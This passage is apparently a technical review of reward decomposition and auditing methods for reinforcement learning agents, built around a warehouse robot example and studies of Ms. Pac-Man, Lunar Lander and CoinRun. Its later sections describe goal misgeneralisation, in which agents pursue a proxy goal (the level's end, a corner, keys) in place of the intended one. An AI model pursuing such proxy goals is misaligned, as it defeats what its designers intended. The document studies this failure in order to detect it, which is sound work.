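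Tracking each reward term separately can be enough to reveal a bad trade-off. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a model trained with PPO on an equally weighted sum of three rewards. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.58 to 0.68, while honesty fell from 0.30 to 0.29 and truthfulness from 0.19 to 0.15. The average of the three scores rose, so a designer who tracked only the average would have seen an improvement.

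The logs can't show how much reward the model could still gain or lose partway through an answer. If an answer is correct but too long, they record both facts, but not which paragraph was responsible for either, or whether a shorter version would also have been correct. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tested the average reward of eight answers as a prediction for every point in the text and found it a poor approximation.

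An auditor can partly fill this gap by cutting an answer off at some point, having the model finish it several times, and scoring each completion on every reward term. The average score on each term estimates that term's value at that point. To compare two possible next sentences, the auditor adds each one to the unfinished answer and repeats the process. Plain text requires no simulator, since the environment only appends what the model writes, but the number of completions grows quickly. Sampling eight completions at each of ten points in a thousand answers requires 80,000 completions.

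## Reading the agent's priorities from the per-term values

Accurate per-term values give one number for each reward term, state and action. The agent's choice depends only on how each term's value differs between actions, so ranking the terms by the size of their values doesn't show the agent's priorities.

### Large values that change nothing

Without discounting, the warehouse robot's delivery term is worth 10 points on either route, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Large constants like this can arise by accident. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds 100 to its term's value for every action. That term may then have the largest value without affecting what the agent does.

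In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four reward terms: ordinary pills, power pills, ghosts and dying. An ordinary pill gave a reward of 1 and a ghost gave between 20 and 160, but the agent trained with equal weights still concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them.

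They then showed people bar charts of the per-term values at selected moments. For this game, the charts covered only the action the agent took. In one example the tallest bar is for ordinary pills, and they take this to mean that pills affected the agent's behaviour most. The chart can't establish that, because it leaves out the other actions. If the agent will eat about as many pills whichever way it turns, pills don't affect which way it turns, however tall their bar is.

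The size of a value helps predict what will happen. If the safety value is −20 for every action, safety has no effect on the choice, but an operator would still want to know that the agent expects a safety problem whatever it does.

### Comparing two actions term by term

Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation for choosing action a₁ over action a₂ as a list with one entry per term:

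Δₖ = wₖQₖ(s, a₁) − wₖQₖ(s, a₂)

Their version has no separate weights. Each entry is a reason for a₁ if positive and against it if negative, and the entries add up to the gap between the two totals. For a language model, an auditor can subtract the estimated values of two candidate sentences in the same way, but the estimates are noisy. With eight sampled completions per sentence, each scored right or wrong and right half the time, the difference has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Reducing that to 2.5 takes 800 completions per sentence.

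A long list of differences is hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the video game Dota 2, where the reward has more than ten terms. They therefore define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts:

- MSX+ is the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum exceeds *d*, the combined size of all the negative reasons.
- MSX− is the smallest set of negative reasons whose combined size exceeds *v*, which is the sum of MSX+ without its smallest member.

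MSX+ gives enough reasons to justify the choice, and MSX− shows why none of them could be left out. Suppose a robot prefers one route to another with differences of +5 for speed, +4 for battery life, +1 for floor wear, −2 for noise and −6 for safety. The disadvantages total 8, which is *d*. Speed alone doesn't exceed 8, but speed and battery life together total 9, so they form MSX+. Without battery life, that total would fall to 5, which is less than the safety disadvantage of 6, so safety alone forms MSX−. The explanation leaves out floor wear and noise.

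For the undiscounted warehouse robot, energy is the sufficient reason for the short route, since its +2 outweighs safety's −1.

That is the reason for taking the short route instead of the long one. If the alternative were staying at the dock, the sufficient reason would be delivery. A reason always explains the choice of one action over another, so anyone who reports a reason should name the alternative.

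Translating the differences back into physical units also helps. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes explanations that say an agent could improve one quality only by making another worse by a stated amount. For the robot, the long route would avoid a fifth of a near miss but add twenty steps. A warehouse manager can disagree with that trade without knowing about reward points. Researchers have since built on these explanations, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other methods.

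### The same route for a different reason

Now suppose the engineer trains the robot with a discount factor of 0.95 and leaves every weight alone. The robot pays for each step as it begins, the possible near miss comes after five steps, and the parcel arrives after ten steps or thirty. The weighted values, rounded, are:

| Term | Short route | Long route | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 5.99 | 2.15 | +3.84 |
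| Safety | −0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Energy | −0.80 | −1.57 | +0.77 |
| Total | 4.41 | 0.58 | +3.84 |

The robot still takes the short route, but now only delivery's advantage is large enough to outweigh safety's disadvantage by itself. Energy's advantage is now slightly too small, at 0.768 before rounding, compared with 0.774 for safety's disadvantage.

Delivery's difference comes from 10 × (0.95¹⁰ − 0.95³⁰). Energy's comes from the same bracket multiplied by 0.1 / (1 − 0.95), so the ratio between them doesn't depend on the length of either route:

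delivery difference / energy difference = 10 × (1 − γ) / 0.1

At a discount factor of 0.95 this is 5. At 0.99 the two terms count equally, and without discounting, the delivery term does not count at all. An engineer who changes the discount factor to help the network learn therefore also changes which term determines the route.

The label "delivery" can also mislead. The parcel arrives on both routes, and the robot crosses the busy aisle because discounting makes an early delivery worth more than a late one. A designer who wants people to be safe and doesn't mind slow parcels would probably not have agreed to that route.

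Splitting the values by time as well as by term makes such cases easier to spot. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) predicts the expected reward at each future step for each action. For the warehouse robot, delivery's +3.84 would appear as +5.99 at step 10 and −2.15 at step 30, showing that only the timing differs.

Their own test used a simulated taxi that can get stuck in traffic and run out of fuel. In one state, the best move was south, which led to an early pickup and drop-off but carried about a 50% risk of running out of fuel. Moving east led to refuelling first. In the step-by-step differences, the fuel risk gave south only a brief advantage before evening out, while the extra driving and refuelling put the eastward route at a lasting disadvantage.

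Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that their predictions are accurate, and the average errors were tiny. But for actions the policy would not have taken, the largest error in a predicted probability was 0.78 for one type of event. Comparing a chosen action with a rejected one requires accurate values for both, so the rejected action's values need their own check.

### Break-even weights

The differences also show how far a weight could move before the choice changed. Write δₖ for the unweighted difference on term k. The two actions tie when all the weighted differences add up to zero, so the break-even weight for term i is

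wᵢ* = −(sum of wₖδₖ over the other terms) / δᵢ

For the undiscounted robot, safety has δ = −0.2 and the other terms contribute +2, so its break-even weight is 10. The full set is:

| Term | Current weight | Break-even, no discounting | Break-even, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | None | 0.015 |
| Safety | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.05 | None |

If the robot trained with a discount factor of 0.95, it would stay on the short route even with the energy term removed, and switching it to the long route would take six times the present safety weight. An engineer who compared the routes without discounting would wrongly expect it to switch if the energy weight fell below half its value or the safety weight more than doubled.

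Decision analysts have long made this kind of calculation. Mareschal and Wolters (1995) presented a method for finding the smallest change in the weights that puts a given option first. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP* calls a criterion "most critical" if its weight needs the smallest change to reverse the ranking of two options.

The most critical criterion need not have the largest weight. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998) gives an example with weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.25, in which the best two options score 22.00 and 21.50. With the other weights held fixed, the two options tie if the first weight rises from 0.20 to 0.233, whereas the largest weight would have to fall from 0.40 to 0.30. Changing the weight of 0.25 doesn't affect which of the two ranks higher, because both score 30 on that criterion.

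All four criteria in that example use the same unit. Triantaphyllou and colleagues warn that adding up different units is "adding apples and oranges", and comparing changes in weights has the same problem. The robot's energy weight needs to fall by 0.05 and its safety weight to rise by 5, but these numbers depend on how the designer measures energy and near misses. Relative changes avoid the problem because the energy weight has to halve and the safety weight has to double whatever the units.

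A break-even weight belongs to one situation. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes this explicit for an assistant that someone has asked to share a document. Completing the task has weight *w* and proper conduct has weight 1 − *w*. The stakes are the margins by which each aim favours its own action, so urgency raises the task stakes and sensitive information raises the conduct stakes. The two actions tie when

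w = conduct stakes / (task stakes + conduct stakes)

With a task weight of 0.3, the assistant should refuse to share the document if the task and conduct stakes are both 2, because the break-even weight is 0.5. If urgency raises the task stakes to 5, the break-even weight falls to 0.29 and the assistant should share the document, even though conduct still has more than twice the weight of the task. The paper models the choice as partly random, so the assistant's behaviour shifts gradually around the break-even point.

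Break-even weights also assume that the agent's later behaviour does not change. The same limit applies to *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), which estimates a value for each tactical aim from recorded matches and then applies other weights to see how the ranking of actions changes. A new ranking shows which action would be better if play afterwards continued as recorded.

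If an agent's values are exact and its policy is optimal for the current weights, the policy stays optimal as a weight changes until the weight passes a break-even point in some state. Beyond that point, changing the action in that state would improve the policy. But a retrained agent may reverse a particular choice before the weight reaches that choice's own break-even point, because a change of action in another state alters what happens after the choice.

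### Influence for continuous actions

Comparing two actions is less useful for a robot that sets motor torques, because it isn't obvious which alternative to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's action would change without a given term. In the ideal version, someone trains the best policy for the full reward, π\*, and the best policy for the reward without term i, π\*₋ᵢ. The influence of term i in state s is the distance between their actions:

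I\*ᵢ(s) = ‖π\*(s) − π\*₋ᵢ(s)‖

This requires retraining the agent once for every term. (Retraining can still be useful for explanation. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, retrain small policies without certain clusters of behaviour, partly because they found few methods for explaining agents with several objectives.)

MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations. The first keeps the current policy's values and subtracts the term from the total:

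‖argmaxₐ Q(s, a) − argmaxₐ Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖, where Q₋ᵢ = Q − wᵢQᵢ

Here "argmax" means the action with the highest value. This needs no retraining, but it ignores any change in what the agent would do afterwards.

The second approximation avoids searching for the best action. It starts from the current action ā and takes one small step in the direction in which the value rises fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇, and its length is the rate of increase. With step size λ, the two steps end at ā + λ∇Q and ā + λ∇Q₋ᵢ, so the distance between them is

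Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖ = λ‖∇(wᵢQᵢ)‖

The second equality holds because the two totals differ only by wᵢQᵢ. A term's influence is therefore the length of its weighted gradient with respect to the action, times a constant that all terms share. To compare terms, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each influence by the sum of all the influences, which cancels the constant, and call the result fractional influence.

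### What influence revealed in two tasks

MacGlashan and colleagues used the measure to diagnose why the two-legged robot in the Bipedal Walker Hardcore task stood still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had a much larger fractional influence than forward progress, whose predicted value was close to zero. As the agent improved, forward progress overtook the penalty.

They tested this diagnosis by gradually increasing the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1. Forward progress then had the larger influence from early on, and early progress was clearly better across ten runs. This is better evidence than the influence plot alone, because a change based on the diagnosis had the predicted effect. But their algorithm eventually learned to walk well without the gradual increase, so the change mainly made learning faster.

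With the formula and constants in the paper, the weight reaches 0.96 after about 5,000 training steps, but the text reports that it came close to 1 after a million. This discrepancy is a reason to check how fast the weight changes before copying the schedule.

MacGlashan and colleagues averaged each reward term's influence over ten training runs in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task. The crash penalty's influence started high and then fell, while the landing reward had little influence at first. The shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout, and several other terms never had much. They suggest that the agent may rely too heavily on shaping and that the terms with little influence may be unnecessary or need more attention.

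Juozapaitis and colleagues had found much the same in this task using minimal sufficient explanations. Near the landing pad, the shaping terms for velocity and distance accounted for the agent's choice, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most there.

This is less clearly a fault. An agent that has learned to slow down in time rarely faces a choice in which one action leads to a crash and another doesn't, so the crash penalty will have little influence even if the agent would give up a lot to avoid crashing. A potential-based shaping term, however, should have no influence at all, so a shaping term with a large influence either isn't potential-based or has a value that the critic learned wrongly.

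### Where the gradient misleads

The gradient measures how strongly a term pulls on the current action, but this can be very different from how far the action would move without the term. Suppose an action is a single number *a*, and two terms have these values:

Q₁ = −(a − 1)², with weight 9

Q₂ = −a², with weight 1

The first term is best at *a* = 1 and the second at *a* = 0. The weighted total, −9(*a* − 1)² − *a*², is highest at *a* = 0.9, where the first term's weighted gradient is −18 × (0.9 − 1) = 1.8 and the second's is −2 × 0.9 = −1.8. These gradients are equal in size, so the formula gives each term half of the influence. But removing the first term moves the best action from 0.9 to 0, while removing the second moves it only to 1. By the ideal definition, the first term therefore has nine times as much influence.

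This holds beyond the example. At the best action, unless it lies at the limit of what the motors can do, the total can't rise in any direction, so the weighted gradients add up to zero. With two terms, the gradients must be equal and opposite. With more terms, no gradient can be longer than the combined length of the others, so no term can have a fractional influence above one half. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate their measure with a dominant term, a term it outweighs, and a third that is large but nearly flat. They assign high influence to the first and low influence to the second. At the exact best action, their formula would give those two almost the same influence.

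The measure is therefore more informative early in training, when the agent is far from the best action, than at the end. It still identifies flat terms correctly, since their gradients are close to zero.

The problem comes from the second approximation. In this example, searching for the best action with and without each term gives the correct values, 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing a term's gradient by the curvature of the remaining terms (how quickly their combined gradient changes as the action changes) takes less compute. It gives 1.8 / 2 = 0.9 for the first term and 1.8 / 18 = 0.1 for the second, but it is exact only for quadratic curves like these. Both corrections also depend on how the critic's predictions vary away from the current action, where the critic may have seen little data.

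### Terms that back each other up

Removing one term at a time can also miss terms that matter. If the chance of a near miss in the discounted warehouse robot example is 0.19 instead of 0.20, the differences in favour of the short route are +3.84 for delivery, +0.77 for energy and −0.74 for safety. Delivery and energy each outweigh safety on their own, so the robot takes the short route whichever single term is removed. A removal test would therefore suggest that none of the terms affects the route.

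The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging the change each term makes when it is added, over every order in which the terms could be added. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) explains it with a parliament of three parties holding 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. A party's number of seats, like a reward weight, is a poor guide to its effect on the result.

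Beechey and colleagues apply the method to what an agent observes, but it also works for reward terms. If the outcome counts as 1 when the robot takes the short route and 0 otherwise, including when there are no terms, then delivery and energy each get half the credit and safety gets none. With the original near-miss chance of 0.20, the values are 5/6 for delivery, 1/3 for energy and −1/6 for safety. A change of one percentage point shifts the credit this much because the outcome can only be one route or the other. The calculation takes little computation once the per-term values are available. Lunar Lander's nine terms give 512 combinations, and evaluating each one only requires adding up numbers the critic has already produced.

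### Summing up many decisions

Each measure so far describes a single state. Describing an agent's priorities in general requires summarizing a measure over many states, and different ways of summarizing can give different results for the same agent.

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100 trips and rewards are not discounted. The aisle is quiet on 90 trips, with a 0.1 chance of a near miss, and busy on the other 10, with a 0.5 chance. On a quiet trip, the short route scores 2 higher than the long route on energy and 0.5 lower on safety, so the robot takes the short route. On a busy trip, the short route scores 2 higher on energy but 2.5 lower on safety, so the robot takes the long route.

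| Summary | Quiet trips | Busy trips | All 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that would change without safety | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Decisions that would change without energy | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Safety's average share of the differences | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| Safety weight at which the choice would flip | 20 | 4 | 4 or 20 |

The share of decisions that would change without a term measures how often the term makes a practical difference. The average share of the differences, used here as the fractional influence, measures how strongly the term typically counts for or against an action, whether or not it changes the outcome. The break-even weights are useful for someone considering changing a weight. Here, any safety weight between 4 and 20 gives the same behaviour, and the current weight of 5 is close to 4, below which the robot would start using the busy aisle.

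Another drawback of averaging fractional influence is that it counts every state equally, even one where the choice of action barely affects any term. Averaging raw influence avoids this, but a few states where the values change sharply with the action can then dominate the average.

The choice of states can matter even more than the choice of summary. An auditor would conclude that safety never affects the robot's route after sampling only quiet trips, and that it always does after sampling only busy ones. Sampling states in proportion to how often they occur shows typical behaviour fairly accurately, but the sample may include very few dangerous moments.

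Several researchers therefore select states where the choice of action matters most. Septon and colleagues ranked states in a driving game by the gap between the best and worst actions. For Ms. Pac-Man, they used the gap between the best and second-best, because many of the game's actions are redundant. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) compares the best action with the average. A state with four actions worth 10, 9.9, 0 and 0 scores 10 by the first rule, 0.1 by the second and about 5 by the third.

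None of these rules is good at finding conflicts between terms. In the warehouse, the gap between the routes is 1.5 points on quiet trips and 0.5 on busy ones, where energy and safety nearly cancel out. All three rules would so favour the quiet trips, where safety changes nothing. An auditor looking for trade-offs would do better to rank states by *d*, the combined size of the reasons against the chosen action, which is 0.5 on quiet trips and 2 on busy ones.

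Septon and colleagues tested how much people learn from the charts and from the choice of states, with 127 participants for the driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Participants had to work out which of two reward terms an agent prioritized. Charts of per-term values improved their answers in both games. Showing high-stakes states instead of randomly sampled ones improved answers overall only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when participants saw no charts.

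Showing high-stakes states may also have helped participants when priorities were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants ranked its priorities correctly 55% of the time with charts of high-stakes states and 44% with charts of random ones, though the margins of error overlap. With videos instead of charts, the figures were 26% and 18%.

These results show that people can read the charts, but are weaker evidence that the charts reveal an agent's priorities. For Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues chose the correct answers by watching each agent's Q-values and actions over several games, so participants with charts saw the same kind of numbers that had helped determine the answers. The agents also learned with the hybrid update, which trains each head as if the agent will next take the action that head values most, so the bars may not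 have matched the rewards the agents went on to collect.

Selecting states by the agent's own values can also miss important ones. If a self-driving car has not learned that a pedestrian outside a crossing matters, its values will barely differ between braking and driving on, so no rule based on those values will select that state. In a study with 72 participants, Huang and colleagues used the video game Pong to test whether people notice such gaps. Trust ratings fell significantly when the selected states included one with a wrong action, but not when an important state was missing. An auditor should therefore list the dangerous situations before looking at the agent's values and include them all, even those where the values hardly differ.

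## Checking the measured priorities against behaviour

Per-term values are predictions of the reward that will follow an action. Something else may be driving the agent's choice even if every prediction is accurate, and an agent can also act on predictions that are badly wrong. To find out which predictions affect the agent's choices, a designer has to compare them with what the agent does.

### Predictions and causes

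Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent to play a simple strategy game in which it must attack one object on the map each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends. The finished agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no alternative, yet its per-term values for damage to friends were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and attribute it to Sarsa, the learning rule whose values include the results of random exploration.

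These values were wrong as forecasts, but they correctly explained the agent's choices, because the agent always took the action with the highest total and the exaggerated penalties counted towards that total. One participant in the study worked out that the agent gave its own destruction a positive value because surviving seemed likely to lead to attacks on its friends.

How closely an agent's actions follow its value estimates depends on the training algorithm. This agent chose its actions directly from those estimates. Soft actor-critic trains its policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so the policy tends to inherit the critic's mistakes. PPO relies mostly on collected returns and uses the critic mainly as a baseline to subtract from them.

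A wrong baseline need not change what the policy learns. Suppose the warehouse robot takes the short route with probability *p* and collects 8, and otherwise takes the long route and collects 7. If the critic predicts *b* for the dock, the average push towards the short route is proportional to

p(1 − p)[(8 − b) − (7 − b)] = p(1 − p)

The critic's prediction cancels out, so the policy moves towards the short route on average whether *b* is 7.5 or 500, although a bad baseline makes learning noisier. PPO usually also uses the critic to estimate rewards beyond the recorded steps, so the critic has some effect on the policy, but less than in soft actor-critic.

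*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a mismatch between a PPO agent's behaviour and its critic's predictions. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. Across 950 images of the game, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

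They then made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back.

Splitting this critic by reward term would not have exposed the problem. The game has only one reward, so a chart would have shown a tall bar labelled "coin" for a position next to a bare wall. The label shows only which reward the prediction was trained on, not what the network responds to. The influence measure of MacGlashan and colleagues has the same weakness because it also comes from the critic.

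### Staging a conflict

The cheapest check is to put the agent in a situation where two terms favour different actions, predict its choice from the per-term values, and see whether the prediction comes true. This requires no retraining. (Researchers test language models in a similar way, with requests that set two values against each other.)

A series of such choices gives more than a yes or no. Without discounting, the warehouse robot saves 2 points of energy by taking the short route and loses 5 points for each expected near miss. Its values therefore predict that it will switch to the long route once the chance of a near miss passes 0.4. A designer can make the aisle gradually busier and record where the robot switches:

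| Chance of a near miss at the switch | Extra steps accepted per near miss avoided | Safety weight that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 2.5 |

If the robot switches at 0.8, it is acting as if its safety weight were half the number in the code. The policy may not be following the critic, the critic may underestimate near misses, or the robot may not be able to tell how busy the aisle is. The designer can test the second explanation by comparing the predicted safety values with recorded near misses. To test the third, the designer can make both routes equally long, so the busy aisle has no advantage. If the robot still enters it, the robot either can't detect the risk or gives it no weight.

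Policies often include some randomness, so each setting needs repeated trials. With 50 trials near the switching point, the measured share of short routes has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

Langosco and colleagues ran a staged choice of this kind, but between visual cues rather than reward terms. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had followed colour more than shape. They left out trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, because those would have given little evidence of what it was aiming for.

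Forcing an agent to take a particular action can also set up a comparison, but one forced action may not be enough. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made a simulated car take its second-best action and then let its policy continue for several steps, to show people both futures side by side. When they picked moments where the Q-values of the actions differed most, the car usually returned to its original path immediately, so the two futures looked almost identical. A designer who wants to see a trade-off should force a longer detour or pick a choice that is hard to undo, such as entering an aisle.

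### Inferring weights from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the agent's behaviour. It can use recordings of ordinary operation as well as staged tests, and it doesn't need a critic. The drawback is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

Suppose an observer knows the robot's three reward terms but not their weights, and sees it take the short route when the chance of a near miss is 0.2. With safety weight w_S and energy weight w_E, this choice makes sense if the expected near misses cost less than the twenty steps saved:

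0.2 × w_S < 20 × w_E, so w_S < 100 × w_E

The true ratio is 50, but a ratio of 99 or a safety weight of zero would fit this choice equally well, so the choice is no evidence that the robot avoids people at all.

A second choice can supply the lower end of the range. If the robot takes the long route when the chance is 0.5, then 0.5 × w_S > 20 × w_E, so the ratio must be above 40. The observer can then design tests to narrow this range of 40 to 100. At a chance of 0.29, the dividing ratio is about 70, and the robot takes the short route, so the ratio is below 70. At 0.36 it takes the short route again, so the ratio is below about 55.

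The parcel arrives on both routes, so the delivery weight cancels out of every comparison between them, and the observer would learn nothing about it even from a thousand such choices. To learn it, the observer has to find a situation where the robot could fail to deliver.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, give a general condition for narrowing the range of possible weights. They infer weights from people's choices between behaviours, but the geometry is the same when an agent chooses. The choices restrict the weights to a cone, which is a set of directions the weight vector could point in. They prove that enough comparisons can make this cone as narrow as desired if the differences between the compared behaviours span every reward dimension. For noisy choices, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of reward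 terms and to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons.

Even with perfect data, an observer can recover only the ratios between weights.

The inference also depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. The robot's break-even safety weight was 10 without discounting but 30 with a discount factor of 0.95, so an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will infer the wrong limit on the safety weight. The observer must also assume that the agent is competent. If the robot has a faulty camera and walks into people it can't see, an observer using inverse reinforcement learning will infer a low safety weight.

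### Retraining with different weights

The check that takes the most compute is to change a reward weight or remove a reward term, train again, and see what changes. Unlike calculations from the current values, retraining lets the agent's later behaviour adapt. But it also produces a new agent, so the test shows what a reward term does in a particular training recipe, not how the original agent makes its choices.

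Two agents can differ considerably even when they are trained the same way. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained pairs of simulated cars to merge into a lane already occupied by another car. Both agents in each pair had the same reward weights and amount of training, and performed nearly as well as possible. Over 1,000 episodes, the pairs differed on the next action between 1,843 and 2,910 times.

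Someone who retrained one agent without a reward term and counted the changed actions could therefore attribute to that term thousands of changes that chance alone would have produced. A fair test needs several agents trained with the original weights and several with the altered ones. The difference between the groups has to be large relative to the variation within them, and returns or outcomes are better to compare than individual actions.

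Removing a reward term also changes how the agent learns. The two-legged robot that stood still might have walked further if a designer had removed the falling penalty and briefly trained it again. That improvement would be weak evidence of how a fully trained robot trades progress against falls.

These limits matter more to an auditor who has to approve the current version than to a designer planning the next one. If a warehouse robot starts using the busy aisle after being retrained without a safety term, the designer learns that the term is worth keeping, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the original robot would avoid people in another building.

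### Leaving out part of the behaviour

In TREX, Rajapakse and colleagues use retraining to find which kinds of behaviour produce a trade-off. They start with an agent that takes a user's preference between two objectives as input, such as equal weight on speed and saving energy. For each preference, they run the agent for 25 episodes and cut the recordings into pieces of 20 steps. A neural network turns each piece into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm groups similar pieces. They then train one small policy to imitate all the recordings and, for each group, another policy to imitate the recordings with that group left out.

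The clearest results come from a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, with equal preference for speed and energy saving:

| Recordings used for training | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) |

Videos of the groups match these numbers. In group 0 the robot takes small, slow hops, while in group 2 it takes long, fast strides. A designer can see from this that the agent balances the two rewards by mixing two ways of moving, which the two average returns alone would not show.

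The weak point of this check is that the imitating policies can differ from the agent they imitate. In a swimming task, with a preference of 0.25 for speed and 0.75 for energy saving, the policy trained on all the recordings had a speed return of 69.8, compared with 51.3 for the original agent. That 36% difference is larger than the effect of leaving out any group, which changed the speed return by at most 28%, so the results for that preference are weak evidence about the original agent. With a preference of 0.75 for speed, leaving out any one group made hardly any difference in either the running or the swimming task, perhaps because the remaining groups contained similar behaviour.

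Rajapakse and colleagues also calculate a score for how much each group shifts the trade-off. Their formula includes the user's preference weights, but the published HalfCheetah scores leave them out and so can't be compared with the scores for the other two robots.

### Preference or ability

An agent that hits people may give safety little weight, or it may be bad at avoiding them. The first problem calls for different weights, and the second for more training or better sensors. Gajcin and colleagues built a method to tell the two apart by comparing a pair of agents. They look at every moment when the agents would choose different actions, then let each agent continue in its own way for up to ten steps. A disagreement counts as a difference of preference if it meets three conditions:

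- Both agents are confident, meaning that each one's best action stands out clearly from the others by its own Q-values.
- Both agents give the starting situation about the same value, after rescaling so that the values are comparable.
- Each agent values the place where it ends up about as highly as the other values its own.

The idea is that two capable drivers with different tastes will each be satisfied with where they end up, while a poor driver will end up somewhere worse.

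For their test, they trained a cautious car with a weight of 0 on progress and compared it with cars that had higher weights:

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious car | Counted as preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The car with a weight of 1 merged behind the other vehicle, as the cautious car did. The other three sped up and merged in front. The method therefore found differences in preference exactly where the cars' strategies differed. It found none between cars with identical weights, or between a fully trained car and one with a tenth of the training.

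However, its measure of confidence is flawed because it depends on the scale of the rewards. It uses a softmax to convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and requires the top share to average more than 0.8 across the two agents. If one action's Q-value is 1 point higher than the only alternative's, its share is 0.73. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises that share to 0.99995 without changing any choice. A threshold that works for one reward function may therefore be meaningless for another.

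A bigger limitation is that the method evaluates both agents using their own value estimates. If a car never learned that pedestrians matter, its estimates could still clearly favour its route and rate the outcome highly, so the method could misclassify a failure to learn as a preference. Comparing the estimates with collected returns would reveal the error if the recorded reward includes a penalty for hitting pedestrians.

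The simplest way to test a single agent's ability is to remove the conflict. If the robot reliably avoids people when doing so takes no extra steps, but not when it takes twenty, the difference probably reflects its priorities. If it hits them in both cases, changing the weights may not help.

### Terms that always went together

Sometimes no measurement on training situations can identify what an agent prioritises. Suppose a robot has one reward term for avoiding people and another for avoiding yellow safety vests, and everyone in the training warehouse wore a vest. The two terms then always had the same value, so

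w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ = (w₁ + w₂)R₁

If every visitor wears a vest, weights of 5 and 1 would give the same total reward as weights of 1 and 5, or 0 and 6. The learned values for the two terms would also be equal, apart from errors in learning. A chart that multiplied these values by the weights would attribute five-sixths of the effect to people and one-sixth to vests, but that split would come from the designer's weights rather than from what the agent had learned. Inverse reinforcement learning would also fail to distinguish the weightings, because they all give the same total reward. Distinguishing them would require a visitor without a vest.

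This can happen even if the designer didn't write the second term. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" required the same behaviour throughout training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still ran competently to the end of the level, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

Their agents made similar mistakes in other games. One trained on mazes with cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another was trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned rewards for using keys to open chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

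A score alone can make this failure look like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference might come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out a related gap in Langosco and colleagues' definition, which requires the agent to receive low reward but does not formally define "low". An auditor should therefore choose a baseline before testing, such as the score of a program that ignores the intended goal.

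Training on a few situations where the two goals require different behaviour can be enough to correct the agent. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

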